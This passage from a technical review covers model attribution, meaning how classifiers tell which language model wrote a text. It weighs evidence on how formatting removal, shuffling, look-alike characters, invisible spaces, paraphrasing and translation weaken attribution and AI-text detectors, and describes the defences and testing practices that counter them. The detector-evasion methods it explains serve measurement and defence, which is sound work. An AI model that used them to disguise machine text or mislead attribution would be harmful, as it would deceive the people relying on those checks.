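Sun and colleagues also got unformatted text by adding an instruction to each prompt that told the four instruction-following models to use plain text only, with no bold, italics, lists, Markdown or HTML. Accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 96.3% for ordinary answers and 93.8% for ordinary answers stripped down to their words.

The instruction lowered accuracy more than stripping did, even though it left the punctuation in place, probably because the models wrote different answers. When asked about replacing Brie, for example, ChatGPT recommended two cheeses in about 30 words instead of listing five. Much of the drop may be due to having less text to judge, and some to the models differing less in what they included.

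The instruction works only for someone who controls the prompt, so anyone who already has the text can only strip the formatting. The instruction may also add a clue about the model, since some models may follow it less faithfully than others.

### Shuffling the words

Shuffling destroys grammar and phrases but keeps every word. As an invented example of how this affects a classifier, suppose model A writes "you can also use feta and you can also use brie" and model B writes "also you can use feta and you can use brie".

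| | also | you | can | use | and | feta | brie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A word-count classifier could choose Model A if "also" appears two or more times. A classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words (*bigrams*) could add a point for each "can also", subtract one for each "also you", and choose Model A if the total is positive. Model A's answer gets 2 points and Model B's gets −1, so the bigram classifier is right about both answers, as is the word-count classifier.

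Shuffling could turn Model A's answer into "use also you brie can feta also and you can use". This still contains "also" twice, so the word-count classifier still attributes it to Model A. But the shuffle has removed "can also" and happened to create "also you". The bigram total is now −1, so the bigram classifier attributes the text to Model B.

The word-count result holds for any text. A linear word-count classifier computes

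$$\text{score}=\sum_v w_v c_v$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times word $v$ occurs and $w_v$ is its weight. Shuffling leaves every $c_v$ unchanged, so it leaves the score unchanged too. For pairs, suppose that two different words occur $c_a$ and $c_b$ times in a text of $n$ words. After a random shuffle, the expected number of times that the second directly follows the first is

$$\frac{c_a c_b}{n}$$

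If a 400-word answer uses "such" four times, always in the phrase "such as", and uses "as" 16 times in all, the phrase will appear 0.16 times on average after the words are shuffled. A classifier that relies on this phrase and was trained only on unshuffled text will fail, but one retrained on shuffled text can learn to use the word "such" as a clue.

Sun and colleagues removed special characters before shuffling the words, so the effect of shuffling is best measured against the stripped text. By that comparison, shuffling lowered accuracy among the chat models from 95.1% to 88.9%, a drop of about 6 points. The drop was 5 points for instruction-following models and 7 for base models. Most of what identifies a model therefore survives in which words it uses and how often it uses them.

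The shuffled words may retain a little information about order. The researchers do not list capitals among the features they removed. If the capitals stayed, the one in "Certainly" would still show that the word began a sentence, and probably began the whole answer.

A language model can also predict much of the original order from the words alone. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words of sentences from the Wall Street Journal. Their program repeatedly cut each sequence into pieces, rearranged them and kept the new arrangement if GPT-2, an early language model, assigned it a higher probability. On average, GPT-2 assigned the final sentences a slightly higher probability than the originals. On a set of standard language-understanding tasks, most models did worse with scrambled input, but restoring the order in this way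 removed most or all of the loss.

Such a program puts the words in a typical order, which may differ from the author's. The reconstructed sentences shared only about half of their word sequences with the originals, by a standard measure of overlap. If a model habitually puts "also" in an unusual place, the program will probably move it to the usual one and erase that part of the fingerprint. Reordering a whole answer would be harder than reordering one sentence.

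Testers could instead shuffle whole sentences, which would remove clues from how a model arranges its points while preserving its phrases. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) uses this kind of shuffle to tell machine text from human text. It measures how predictable the text is to a small language model before and after the shuffle. Machine texts tended to be more alike in predictability before the shuffle and to vary more after it. This is evidence that sentence order carries information about whether a human or a machine wrote the text, but the experiment didn't test whether it can identify which model did.

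### Shuffling the letters

Shuffling letters destroys the words as well, and Sun and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy among chat models to 39.1%. This is still well above the 20% expected by chance, with a standard error of only 0.7 points on 5,000 answers, although they describe it as approaching chance. About a quarter of the original advantage over guessing remained.

Letter frequencies probably do not account for all of this, because the researchers found them almost identical across models. Text length may be another clue, since the classifier's 512-token limit only partly removes differences in length. A tester could check this by cutting every text to the same number of letters before shuffling.

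The limit also complicates any shuffling test. If a program shuffles a whole answer before cutting it to 512 tokens, the classifier receives words from the end of the answer that the cut would otherwise have removed. Shuffling then changes which words the classifier reads as well as their order. Cutting the answer before shuffling it prevents this.

### Missing and misspelled words

No published attribution test on texts with missing or damaged words comes close to the two studies above, but a simple calculation shows roughly what to expect. If software drops each word with probability $q$, regardless of what the word is, the expected count of every word is multiplied by $1-q$. For a word-count classifier, a 400-word answer that loses 20% of its words this way is therefore much like a 320-word answer.

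Deletion affects phrases more than single words. A pair of neighbouring words survives only if both words do, which has probability $(1-q)^2$, or 64% in this case. For a run of three words, the probability is 51%. Deletion also creates false pairs by joining words that were not neighbours. Masking, which puts a placeholder where each missing word was, avoids false pairs and preserves the text's length, so the two operations need separate tests.

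Experiments on text by human authors support the idea that the amount of missing text matters more than the kind. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) tested how well language models could tell which novelist wrote a passage after the text was altered. Masking function words and shuffling word order lowered accuracy the most. When the researchers masked different types of function word, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of words masked, with correlations stronger than −0.9 for the two best models. They concluded that the type of word mattered little by comparison. Removing capitals and punctuation lowered accuracy only slightly, much as it did for chat models.

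A word-count classifier misses a misspelled word, because "certianly" doesn't match "certainly". A classifier that also counts character sequences can still use part of the word. "Certainly" contains seven three-letter sequences (cer, ert, rta, tai, ain, inl and nly), and "certianly" contains three of them. This is a reason to include character sequences in a classifier for text that people have typed or scanned.

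*Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) trained a single classifier both to detect machine text and to name the model behind it, then applied the classifier, without retraining it, to text altered by Mutant-X. This program searches for word replacements that mislead an attribution classifier while preserving the meaning. The changes harmed attribution more for some source models than for others, so an average over all candidates can hide a model whose text is easy to disguise.

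### What tests of human-versus-machine detection add

In 2024, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues released RAID, a public benchmark for the related task of telling machine text from human text. It contains machine-written texts from 11 generators and 11 altered versions of each text. The alterations include misspellings, missing articles, changed capitals, extra spaces and replaced characters.

In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) ran seven detectors on a sample of RAID. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of human texts. The table gives the share of machine texts that three of the detectors caught. "Entropy gap" is based on the attribution method of Radvand and colleagues, but here it only had to tell machine texts from human ones.

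| Change to the machine text | Median share of tokens changed | Binoculars | Entropy gap | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 61.3% |
| Misspellings | 1.2% | 78.4% | 72.3% | 58.1% |
| Articles deleted | 2.7% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 50.0% |
| Initial capitals changed | 4.0% | 74.1% | 65.4% | 45.0% |
| Extra spaces | 12.4% | 70.1% | 55.8% | 37.7% |
| Synonyms | 18.3% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 13.7% |
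| Look-alike characters | 96.3% | 37.6% | 40.6% | 91.4% |
| Invisible spaces | 98.4% | 99.1% | 45.6% | 100.0% |

In the first six rows, damage grows with the number of changed tokens. Misspellings did little harm because RAID introduces few of them, so the result doesn't show that text full of errors would be equally easy to detect.

The high figures for invisible spaces are misleading because only the machine texts contained these spaces, while the thresholds came from unaltered human texts. A text with an invisible character between every pair of letters is probably very predictable to a language model, and the log-likelihood detector flags predictable text as machine-written. It would probably have flagged human texts with invisible spaces too.

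These results are closer to fixed-classifier tests than to retrained ones, since the detectors' thresholds came from unaltered text.

Which changes do the most damage also depends on the detector. *SPADE* (2026) reports that its detector reached an AUROC of 90.4% on RAID texts with look-alike characters, and 96.0% to 98.1% on texts with misspellings, extra spaces or deleted articles. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi, found that misspellings damaged its detector the most and look-alike characters the least. A tester therefore can't assume that a change that barely affects one detector will be harmless to another, let alone to an attribution classifier.

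RAID could support a direct test of attribution because it records which generator wrote each text and includes altered versions of it. A tester would train a classifier to identify the generator, first on intact text and then on each altered version, without splitting texts from the same prompt between the training and test sets. The generators range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the results would describe older models, but they would show which kinds of damage remove a fingerprint and which only cause errors in a classifier trained on intact text.

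### Look-alike characters and invisible spaces

Computers store some letters that look the same on screen as different characters, such as the Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о". Someone who wants to mislead a classifier can replace one with the other without changing what a reader sees. RAID makes every possible replacement of this kind. According to Radvand and colleagues, its other invisible attack puts a zero-width space (a character that takes up no room on screen) before and after every visible character.

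Both attacks work by changing the tokens. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may store "tomato" as one or two tokens. If the word contains Cyrillic letters, it no longer matches those tokens, and the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces. A word-count classifier also fails to match the word.

The attack also increases the number of tokens in the text, and most neural classifiers accept only a limited number, so they may miss part of it. For example, if a 300-word answer normally takes 400 tokens but takes 1,600 after the attack, a classifier with a limit of 512 tokens will receive only the first third, or about 100 words.

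In the RAID experiment, the detectors read up to 512 tokens. Li and colleagues report that this limit cut short 87.3% of the texts with look-alike characters and 99.4% of those with invisible spaces, compared with 5.2% of unaltered texts. Because the detectors read much less of the altered texts, a drop in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of the characters alone.

The same effect may have lowered the letter-shuffling result for chat models. A tokenizer splits strings of random letters into small pieces, so 512 tokens would cover much less of each answer.

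Neither attack destroys information for an observer who notices it, and Radvand and colleagues point out that a simple preprocessing step can undo both. Other damage is harder to repair. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that its preprocessing only partly corrects RAID's misspellings and doesn't restore deleted articles such as "the". A program can replace look-alike characters with the original letters by rule, but it has to guess where an article was deleted.

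### Limiting what a single token can do

Many detectors give each token a score and average the scores, so a few damaged tokens can outweigh hundreds of undamaged ones. One such score is *rank*, the token's position in a language model's list of likely next tokens. Machine-written text tends to have low ranks. Suppose 99 tokens in a 100-token text have rank 3 and a typing error has rank 20,000. The average rank is about 203, and the text no longer looks machine-written.

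*Clipping* solves this by capping each token's score before averaging. Li and colleagues arrange the scores so that higher values favour machine authorship, choose a floor $a$, and replace each token's score $\phi$ with

$$\phi^{(a)}=\max\{\phi,a\}$$

For the rank detector, this means setting a maximum rank. For seven of RAID's 11 alterations, the researchers' tuning procedure chose a maximum of 66. With that maximum, the average in the example is 3.6, close to its value before the error.

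In a controlled experiment, the researchers took three language models' continuations of news, encyclopedia passages and stories, and replaced 20% of the tokens with human passages at random places. Binoculars caught 92.0% of the unaltered texts but only 58.8% after the replacement, and clipping raised its rate to 85.7%. The rank detector's rate fell from 70.7% to 0.1%, and clipping raised it to 21.5%.

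An extreme score is sometimes real evidence of human authorship, and clipping weakens that evidence. In this experiment, clipping made five of the seven detectors worse on unaltered text. On RAID, a cap chosen for text with synonyms replaced raised Binoculars' detection rate on that text from 43.6% to 49.9%, but lowered its rate on unaltered text from 80.0% to 70.7%.

A cap also helps little when almost every token has changed. For look-alike characters, tuning resulted in no cap for Binoculars, so its rate stayed at 37.6%. The researchers chose these caps knowing how the text had been altered, which an observer usually doesn't know. A single cap for all 11 alterations raised the average rate from 37.9% to 57.6% for the rank detector, but only from 72.2% to 72.3% for Binoculars.

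A cap can also be used for attribution, but it has to limit scores in both directions. When an observer compares two models token by token, a damaged token may wrongly favour either one. Trained classifiers can have milder protection built in. Modarres and colleagues use the logarithm of each word's count in their TF-IDF features, which limits the effect of repeating a word. A word that occurs 20 times counts about four times as much as one that occurs once.

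No cap can help if the changes make one source's text exactly like another's. Li and colleagues work out when this is possible. Let $p_1$ be a model's probability for a token after some preceding text, $p_0$ a human writer's probability, and $\epsilon$ the probability that an editor replaces the token. The editor can imitate the human writer perfectly if, for every token and every preceding text,

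$$p_0\ge(1-\epsilon)\,p_1$$

Each of the model's tokens then survives no more often than the human would have written it, so the editor can choose replacements that make up the difference. If no token is more than 1.25 times as likely under the model as under the human, replacing 20% of the tokens is enough to match the human's distribution, since $1-0.2=1/1.25$. If the editor replaces too few tokens to do this, then under the paper's assumptions a suitable test makes fewer errors as the text gets longer.

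The same algebra applies with a second language model in place of the human. It describes an editor who knows both sources' probabilities and chooses every replacement to deceive. Careless copying or faulty scanning would have to damage far more of the text to hide its source, and might not hide it even then.

### Checking a drop in accuracy

Before extracting any features, a tester should delete invisible characters, map look-alikes to ordinary letters and convert variant characters to a standard form. The standard conversion called NFKC, which Modarres and colleagues use in their surface normalisation, is not enough because it turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but doesn't turn a Cyrillic "о" into a Latin one or delete a zero-width space. Normalisation can also remove real differences between models, for example by turning a single ellipsis character into three full stops, so the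 tester should normalise the intact baseline in the same way. If accuracy recovers after normalisation, the attack had disrupted the classifier's input without removing the fingerprint.

A change to the text can also make the classifier read less of it. To check for this, the tester can compare the number of tokens, and the share of texts that exceed the classifier's token limit, before and after the change. If the classifier is reading less, the tester can cut the intact texts to the passages it still reads and measure the baseline again.

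Every feature, including embeddings, needs to be recomputed after the text is altered. If a program counts headings in the original and then strips the formatting, the classifier will still have the heading counts, and the formatting will seem not to matter. Modarres and colleagues recompute embeddings from each altered text.

Changing punctuation, Markdown and white space in separate runs would show which of them caused most of the base models' 12-point loss. For deletion, misspelling and other random damage, the tester should also try several rates, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, because a single rate can't show whether accuracy declines steadily or drops sharply at some point. The tester should repeat each rate with different random choices.

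## Paraphrasing, translating and summarising

Cropping, stripping and shuffling leave behind words that the model generated, whereas rewriting replaces the words and sentences but keeps most of the content. Rewriting also adds stylistic patterns from the person or program that does it. Providers can use it to conceal which model produced a text, but much of it happens for ordinary reasons, as when someone asks a chatbot to polish a draft or translate an email.

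*Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that a rewriter's habits can be strong. When language models rewrote personal narratives, 13 markers of style shifted in consistent directions and the texts became more alike. Attempts to match each rewritten text to its original by style failed for over 85% of the texts, even with the model that preserved style best. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), a classifier told rewritten mathematical problems from the originals with an AUROC of 88.0%, mostly from the phrasing and framing of the rewrites. It also worked on rewrites by models it had not been trained on.

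A rewriter's habits don't necessarily hide the source. Suppose that Model A opens 80% of its answers with "Certainly" and 20% with "Sure", while Model B does the reverse. An observer who goes by the opening is right 80% of the time. What happens next depends on the rewriter:

- If it always turns "Certainly" into "Of course" and "Sure" into "Absolutely", a classifier trained on the original answers finds neither of its cues. A retrained classifier learns the new words and is still right 80% of the time.
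- If it turns both openings into "Of course", the cue is gone for every classifier.
- If it writes "Of course" for 75% of the "Certainly" openings and 25% of the "Sure" openings, and "Absolutely" for the rest, then 65% of A's answers and 35% of B's begin with "Of course". A retrained classifier is right 65% of the time.

A phrase that the rewriter adds to every text carries no information about the source. A retrained classifier can learn to ignore it, but a fixed classifier may attribute every rewritten text to the candidate that uses the phrase most often.

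### Three kinds of rewriting

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each answer, translate it into Chinese or summarise it in one paragraph. They trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text.

| What the classifier received | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four instruction-following models (chance 25%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
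| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

The 97.8% figure for original chat answers is probably a mistake or from another run, since the paper gives 97.1% everywhere else. With either figure as the baseline, about 92% of the advantage over guessing remained after paraphrasing, and about half remained after summarising.

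Using GPT-4o mini as the rewriter is a small weakness, because it comes from the same family as GPT-4o, one of the five chat models, and may have preserved that model's habits better than the others'. A rewriter unrelated to any of the five would avoid this problem.

### Does the meaning identify the model?

Sun and colleagues infer from these results that meaning matters more than exact word choice in identifying a model. This would follow if a paraphrase kept only the meaning, but their published example keeps much more.

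The example is an answer about coping with loneliness. The original has a one-sentence introduction, a numbered list of 11 suggestions with bold headings, and a closing reminder. The paraphrase keeps the suggestions, their order and their formatting, and slightly rewords the introduction and reminder. It also keeps some of the wording, including "phone calls, video chats, or messaging". Claude's answer to the same question has seven numbered categories with short bullet points under each, so an observer could tell it from the paraphrase by layout alone.

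Layout is a strong cue for identifying chat models, since Markdown alone identified the right one 73.1% of the time. A translation can preserve the layout, the order of the points and much of the difference in length between models. Translation also tends to replace a given word consistently, so an English phrase that a model uses often may become a Chinese phrase that appears often in the translations.

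The results for the base models fit this explanation. These models write mostly plain text, so a paraphraser has little layout to preserve, and paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of identifying them by 16 points, compared with 6 for the chat models. This is only suggestive, because base models were also harder to identify after other changes.

The summaries come closer to testing meaning, because a single paragraph has no headings or lists. But the 58.1% figure could still overstate or understate how much the content reveals. The summary of the loneliness answer begins with almost the same sentence as the original, so it keeps some of the wording. It also omits details that might have helped to identify the model.

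A better test would separate these cues by having a program extract the claims from each answer, put them in random order, and write them up as plain prose of a fixed length. If a classifier trained on these texts still identified the model, the choice of content would be the likely reason. Removing the Markdown before paraphrasing would be an easier first step.

### Paraphrasing and surface normalisation together

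Modarres and colleagues ran something close to that easier test, but in the opposite order. They paraphrased either about a third of the sentences in each answer (P1) or the whole answer (P2), then applied the T3 treatment to both versions (P1* and P2*). T3 strips surface features and apparently crops the text. Random guessing among the eight models would be 12.5% accurate.

| Signals | Intact | P1 | P2 | P1* | P2* | Share of the intact advantage left at P2* |
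|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 52.42% | 50.86% | 48.12% | 24.48% | 23.08% | 27% |
| Stylometric | 60.72% | 58.20% | 53.32% | 46.51% | 41.79% | 61% |
| Lexical | 80.07% | 74.42% | 68.18% | 61.01% | 53.94% | 61% |
| Semantic | 66.04% | 63.69% | 57.81% | 47.51% | 41.90% | 55% |
| All four combined | 81.41% | 77.85% | 71.86% | 61.47% | 55.87% | 63% |

Full paraphrasing lowered combined accuracy by 9.6 points, less than the 14.4-point drop from the T3 treatment alone. Rewording only a third of the sentences lowered it by 3.6 points, so the loss was roughly proportional to the amount of text rewritten.

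Accuracy from the behavioural counts fell by only about 4 points under full paraphrasing, probably because the researchers had told the paraphraser to keep the tone, the organisation of lists and the approximate length. Surface normalisation then removed most of these cues, and accuracy fell to 23.08%.

The two treatments seem to damage mostly different parts of the fingerprint. Their separate losses add up to 23.9 points, close to the 25.5 points lost when both are applied. If both had mainly removed the same cues, the joint loss would have been much smaller than the sum.

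A classifier using word and character counts still reaches 53.94% after a program has reworded all the text. The paraphraser had to keep names, numbers and facts, but these are of limited use to the classifier because the test prompts differ from the training prompts. For example, knowing that a model often recommends feta doesn't help identify its answer to a question about tax. Much of the surviving signal probably lies in words that recur across subjects and that the paraphraser either left alone or replaced consistently.

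Combined accuracy was 1.3 points higher than lexical accuracy on intact text and 3.7 points higher on text paraphrased at P2, so the other signals become more useful once a program has changed the wording.

For the six pairs of closely related Llama models, combined accuracy at P2* was between 54.7% and 59.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

In one of the teacher–student pairs, paraphrasing weakened a cue that surface cleaning barely affected. Modarres and colleagues could tell a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from its 8-billion-parameter student with 99.4% accuracy from the behavioural counts alone. After the T3 treatment, which leaves little besides length and repetition to count, accuracy was still 98.4%. Full paraphrasing without T3 lowered it to 73.1%. Perhaps one of the two models wrote unusually long or repetitive answers and GPT-4o mini tidied them up, but the published accuracies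 aren't enough to confirm this.

The same paraphraser lowered accuracy less in other languages. In separate tests, full paraphrasing lowered combined accuracy by 7.1 points on Persian answers and 4.2 points on Chinese answers. The fingerprints may survive paraphrasing better in those languages, or GPT-4o mini may have changed the text less. A tester can check by measuring how many word or character sequences each paraphrase shares with its original.

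### What a "semantic" signal contains

Accuracy from embeddings fell by 8.2 points under full paraphrasing, even though the paraphraser was supposed to preserve the meaning. Removing only capitals, punctuation and symbols also lowered accuracy.

This is because an embedding network computes its list of numbers from the text's tokens, which change when capitals or punctuation change. The network also has no separate set of numbers for meaning. Bullet points, a chatty tone or a formal opening help show what kind of text it is processing, so they can influence the same numbers as the subject matter. A classifier trained on those numbers can use any of these influences.

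Word counts also capture part of a text's content, so a drop in "lexical" accuracy doesn't prove that the text lost only style.

### Subtracting what all the answers share

Most of what an embedding captures is the subject of the answer, which says little about which model wrote it when every model answers the same questions. Modarres and colleagues removed much of this shared part with what they call a prompt-neutralised embedding. For prompt $p$, let $e_{p,m}$ be the embedding of model $m$'s answer and $K$ the number of models. The neutralised embedding is

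$$e'_{p,m}=e_{p,m}-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e_{p,j}$$

Suppose there are two models and each embedding has only two numbers:

| | Question about cheese | Question about tax |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's answer | (10.2, 3.1) | (1.2, 7.1) |
| Model B's answer | (9.8, 2.9) | (0.8, 6.9) |
| Mean | (10.0, 3.0) | (1.0, 7.0) |
| Model A minus the mean | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Model B minus the mean | (−0.2, −0.1) | (−0.2, −0.1) |

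In the original embeddings, the difference between the questions is much larger than the difference between the models. After the subtraction, each model has the same position for both questions. Real answers are much less regular, but neutralising the embeddings still raised accuracy from 41.90% to 59.39% at P2*, the strongest alteration. All four signal groups combined reached 55.87%.

An ordinary observer doesn't have the other models' answers needed for this subtraction, and often doesn't know the prompt either. An auditor who knew the prompt could get a new answer from every candidate model and subtract the average of those answers, but Modarres and colleagues did not test this. The 59.39% accuracy shows that more of the fingerprint survives than the standard classifiers could use, but it doesn't show that an observer could reach the same accuracy.

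### Applying an existing classifier to rewritten text

The results so far come from classifiers trained on rewritten text. Two groups that built dedicated attribution classifiers ran fixed-classifier tests instead.

In *FDLLM*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 7B to identify which of 20 models wrote a text in English or Chinese. The fine-tuned model was right 96.6% of the time on unaltered text, compared with 5% for guessing. They then used GPT-4.1 to polish or translate other texts. In a separate test, they had a language model replace three or five of the rarest content words in each text with synonyms.

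| Alteration | Attributed to the wrong model, English | Attributed to the wrong model, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three synonyms | 3.05% | 5.03% |
| Five synonyms | 3.31% | 6.55% |
| Polishing | 29.67% | 25.29% |
| Translation | 66.55% | 52.05% |

Fu and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they include texts that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. It misattributed about 3.4% of unaltered texts, so replacing a few English words had no visible effect. The same problem complicates their comparison with older classifiers. LM-D, for example, misattributed about 32% of texts with three synonyms, averaged over both languages, but it had already misattributed about 25% of unaltered texts. The change in accuracy on the same texts would be a fairer measure.

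Polishing also shortened the English texts by 57 tokens on average, which may have caused some of the errors. There were only 600 polished texts, half in each language, so the English figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

*Two Birds with One Stone* used a program to translate English texts into French and back, a method called back-translation, and gave the results to a classifier trained on the originals. Accuracy fell by 11.5 points on average, and by between 4.4 and 17.0 points depending on which of eight models had written the text. Mutant-X, which replaces words, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, with the largest drop, 9.0 points, on text by GPT-4.

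Back-translation reduced the classifier's accuracy most on text by LLaMA 65B, which it had originally identified only 57.4% of the time, and least on text by Vicuna 13B, which it had identified 91.8% of the time. The test used 500 texts, or about 60 per model if evenly divided, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain. The researchers do not claim that their classifier is especially resistant to rewriting.

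These results do not contradict those of Sun and colleagues, whose classifiers correctly attributed 91.8% of translated chat answers. Those classifiers were trained on translations, whereas Fu and colleagues' classifier was not and had four times as many candidates. Measuring how much of the gap comes from retraining requires running both tests on the same texts.

### Both tests on the same rewritten texts

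In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tried to identify which of seven models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, had written each of a set of financial-risk summaries. He had language models rewrite the summaries in four ways: back-translation, paraphrasing, style transfer (imitating the risk sections of companies' annual reports) and evasion (making the source harder to identify by style). With equally many summaries from each model, random guessing would be correct 14.3% of the time.

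Two classifiers trained only on original text gave these results:

| Text | Word counts (TF-IDF) | Fine-tuned neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Back-translation | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Style transfer | 29.0% | 9.4% |
| Evasion | 46.9% | 48.9% |

Armstrong then trained a character-sequence classifier in three ways: on original text only, on original text plus examples of all four kinds of rewriting, and on original text plus examples of every kind except the one being tested.

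| Text | Originals only | All four kinds added | Tested kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Style transfer | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Evasion | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Adding rewritten examples raised accuracy on the same kind of text from 51.0% to 99.8%, so a tester who ran only the fixed classifier would wrongly conclude that paraphrasing had destroyed about half of the fingerprint. The last column suggests that the observer may not need examples of the exact kind of rewriting used. However, all four kinds came from one experimental set-up and may resemble one another more than they resemble rewriting elsewhere.

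The near-perfect scores call for some caution, partly because all the texts belong to one narrow genre. Armstrong also does not state whether he kept all versions of a summary together when he split the texts into training and test sets. If he didn't, the classifier could have recognised companies, figures or phrases it had seen in another version during training. He also used a paraphraser from a different family than the source model. If that meant different paraphrasers for different sources, the paraphraser's own style would have helped to reveal the source. These problems could inflate the retrained scores, but they don't change the finding that the fixed classifiers got roughly half or more of the texts wrong under every kind of rewriting except back-translation.

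The neural network's 9.4% under style transfer is below chance, so the rewriting must have pushed texts systematically towards the wrong candidates. Letting the classifier withhold a verdict when it is unsure might avoid such errors. Armstrong tested *conformal prediction*, which returns a list of every plausible source instead of a single name. He set it so that the list should include the true source for about 95% of unaltered texts, added human writing as an eighth possible source, and counted a verdict only when the list contained exactly one name.

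The method gave a verdict for only 5.8% of paraphrased texts, and the verdict was wrong for 0.3% of all paraphrased texts. After style transfer, it gave a verdict for 54.7% of texts and named the wrong model for 40.8% of all texts. For the worst-affected source model, it named the wrong model for 85.7% of texts. A rewriter can make one model's text look convincingly like another's, so an observer has to test an "unsure" option on rewritten text as well before relying on it.

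## Related models, new prompts, other languages and later versions

Most results so far come from favourable conditions. The candidates are usually unrelated models, the classifier has been trained on similar prompts, all the texts are in one language, and the model that wrote the text is always among the candidates. An observer can rarely count on all these conditions outside an experiment.

### Related models after perturbation

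An observer may need to tell apart two models from one family, for example to check whether a service has replaced a large model with a smaller version. Modarres and colleagues ran their perturbation tests on six pairs of Llama models and three teacher-student pairs. The table shows five of these nine pairs. Guessing gives 50%, and the last column shows the share of the advantage over guessing that remained after the strongest treatment.

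| Pair | Intact | Surface normalisation (T3) | Full paraphrase (P2) | Both (P2*) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 62.14% | 57.07% | 55.82% | 54.69% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 70.71% | 66.77% | 62.64% | 59.89% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its 4B student | 74.27% | 71.25% | 67.40% | 65.57% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B and its 2B student | 76.94% | 68.42% | 71.93% | 62.84% | 48% |
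| Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8B student | 99.69% | 98.56% | 88.22% | 83.08% | 67% |

The classifier can barely distinguish the two sizes of Llama 3.1 from a single answer. Its accuracy of 54.69% on 1,598 answers is almost four standard errors above guessing, so some signal remains. If its errors were independent and it recognised both models equally well, a majority vote over about 300 answers from the same source would be right 95% of the time. For the Mistral pair, five answers would be enough.

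Across the six Llama pairs, between 36% and 51% of the advantage survived, compared with 63% among the eight unrelated families. But the Mistral student and the teacher it was distilled from kept 67%, so a tester can't predict from shared lineage how fragile the difference between two models will be.

It doesn't predict which alteration will do the most damage either. The Gemma pair lost 9 points when the researchers removed formatting from the cropped answers, but only 5 under full paraphrasing. For the Mistral pair, paraphrasing did far more damage than surface normalisation, as it did to the behavioural counts alone. Someone who tested only one of these treatments would therefore badly misjudge one of the pairs.

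Modarres and colleagues tested their LoRA variants only on intact text, so it is unknown whether an observer could still detect fine-tuning in edited text. Accuracy was already low for the adapted Llama models, so little would remain if editing reduced it even moderately.

### Tasks that leave a model little choice

In the same study, the researchers trained a classifier on three of the four prompt collections and tested it on intact answers to the fourth, which has 40 prompts for each of five tasks. The classifier chose among the usual eight candidates.

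| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arguing a case or giving advice | 95.31% |
| Creative writing | 87.81% |
| Explaining a concept | 84.69% |
| Combining four supplied notes | 39.38% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.94% |

In a rewriting task, all eight models receive the same passage, which fixes the content and much of the vocabulary. When a user asks for advice, the model's own habits determine what it recommends, how many options it gives and how it lays them out, and each of these can help identify the model.

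The models still differ on the constrained tasks, but the material shared by all eight answers to a prompt obscured much of the difference. When the researchers subtracted the average embedding of each prompt's eight answers, accuracy from embeddings rose from 30.31% to 48.75% on rewriting and from 26.25% to 53.13% on combining notes.

Results also varied by model. The classifier correctly identified 30 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 rewrites and all 40 of its combined notes, but only five of GPT-4.1's 40 rewrites, no better than guessing. The high figures for Claude may be misleading, because a classifier that defaulted to Claude in uncertain cases would also produce them. The training texts may have included few tasks of this kind, which could explain part of the overall drop. A classifier trained on rewriting tasks might do better.

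Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness on OpenTuringBench, a benchmark of news articles by seven small open models. When those models revised and continued human-written articles, the best of ten attribution methods scored 41.92%, and a version of Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 28.64% (chance is 14.3%). When each model rewrote its own earlier articles, the same two methods scored 98.79% and 79.52%. A model can evidently still be identified after rewriting alone, but attribution becomes hard when the model starts from someone else's text, some of which may remain in the result.

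People often ask chatbots to polish their drafts. A classifier's high accuracy on answers to open questions is poor evidence that it could identify which model polished a draft.

### New prompts and new genres

A classifier can also lose accuracy because the prompts are unfamiliar. Modarres and colleagues trained on three of their four prompt collections, tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each collection. Accuracy on intact text averaged 75.52%, compared with 81.41% when they trained on all four collections. New prompts lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on intact text and by 4.8 points under both T3 and P2*. Those two treatments themselves lowered it by 14.4 and 25.5 points, so in this study editing the text had a larger effect than changing the prompts.

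Accuracy varied widely around this average. Two of the collections are samples from the same source, so when the researchers tested the classifier on one, it had always trained on the other. Accuracy on these two was 84.19% and 81.41%, compared with 68.63% and 67.88% on the other two. The 68.63% is for the collection with the constrained tasks, and would be 89% without the rewriting and note-combining tasks. Most of the drop on that collection is therefore due to these tasks rather than to the novelty of the prompts.

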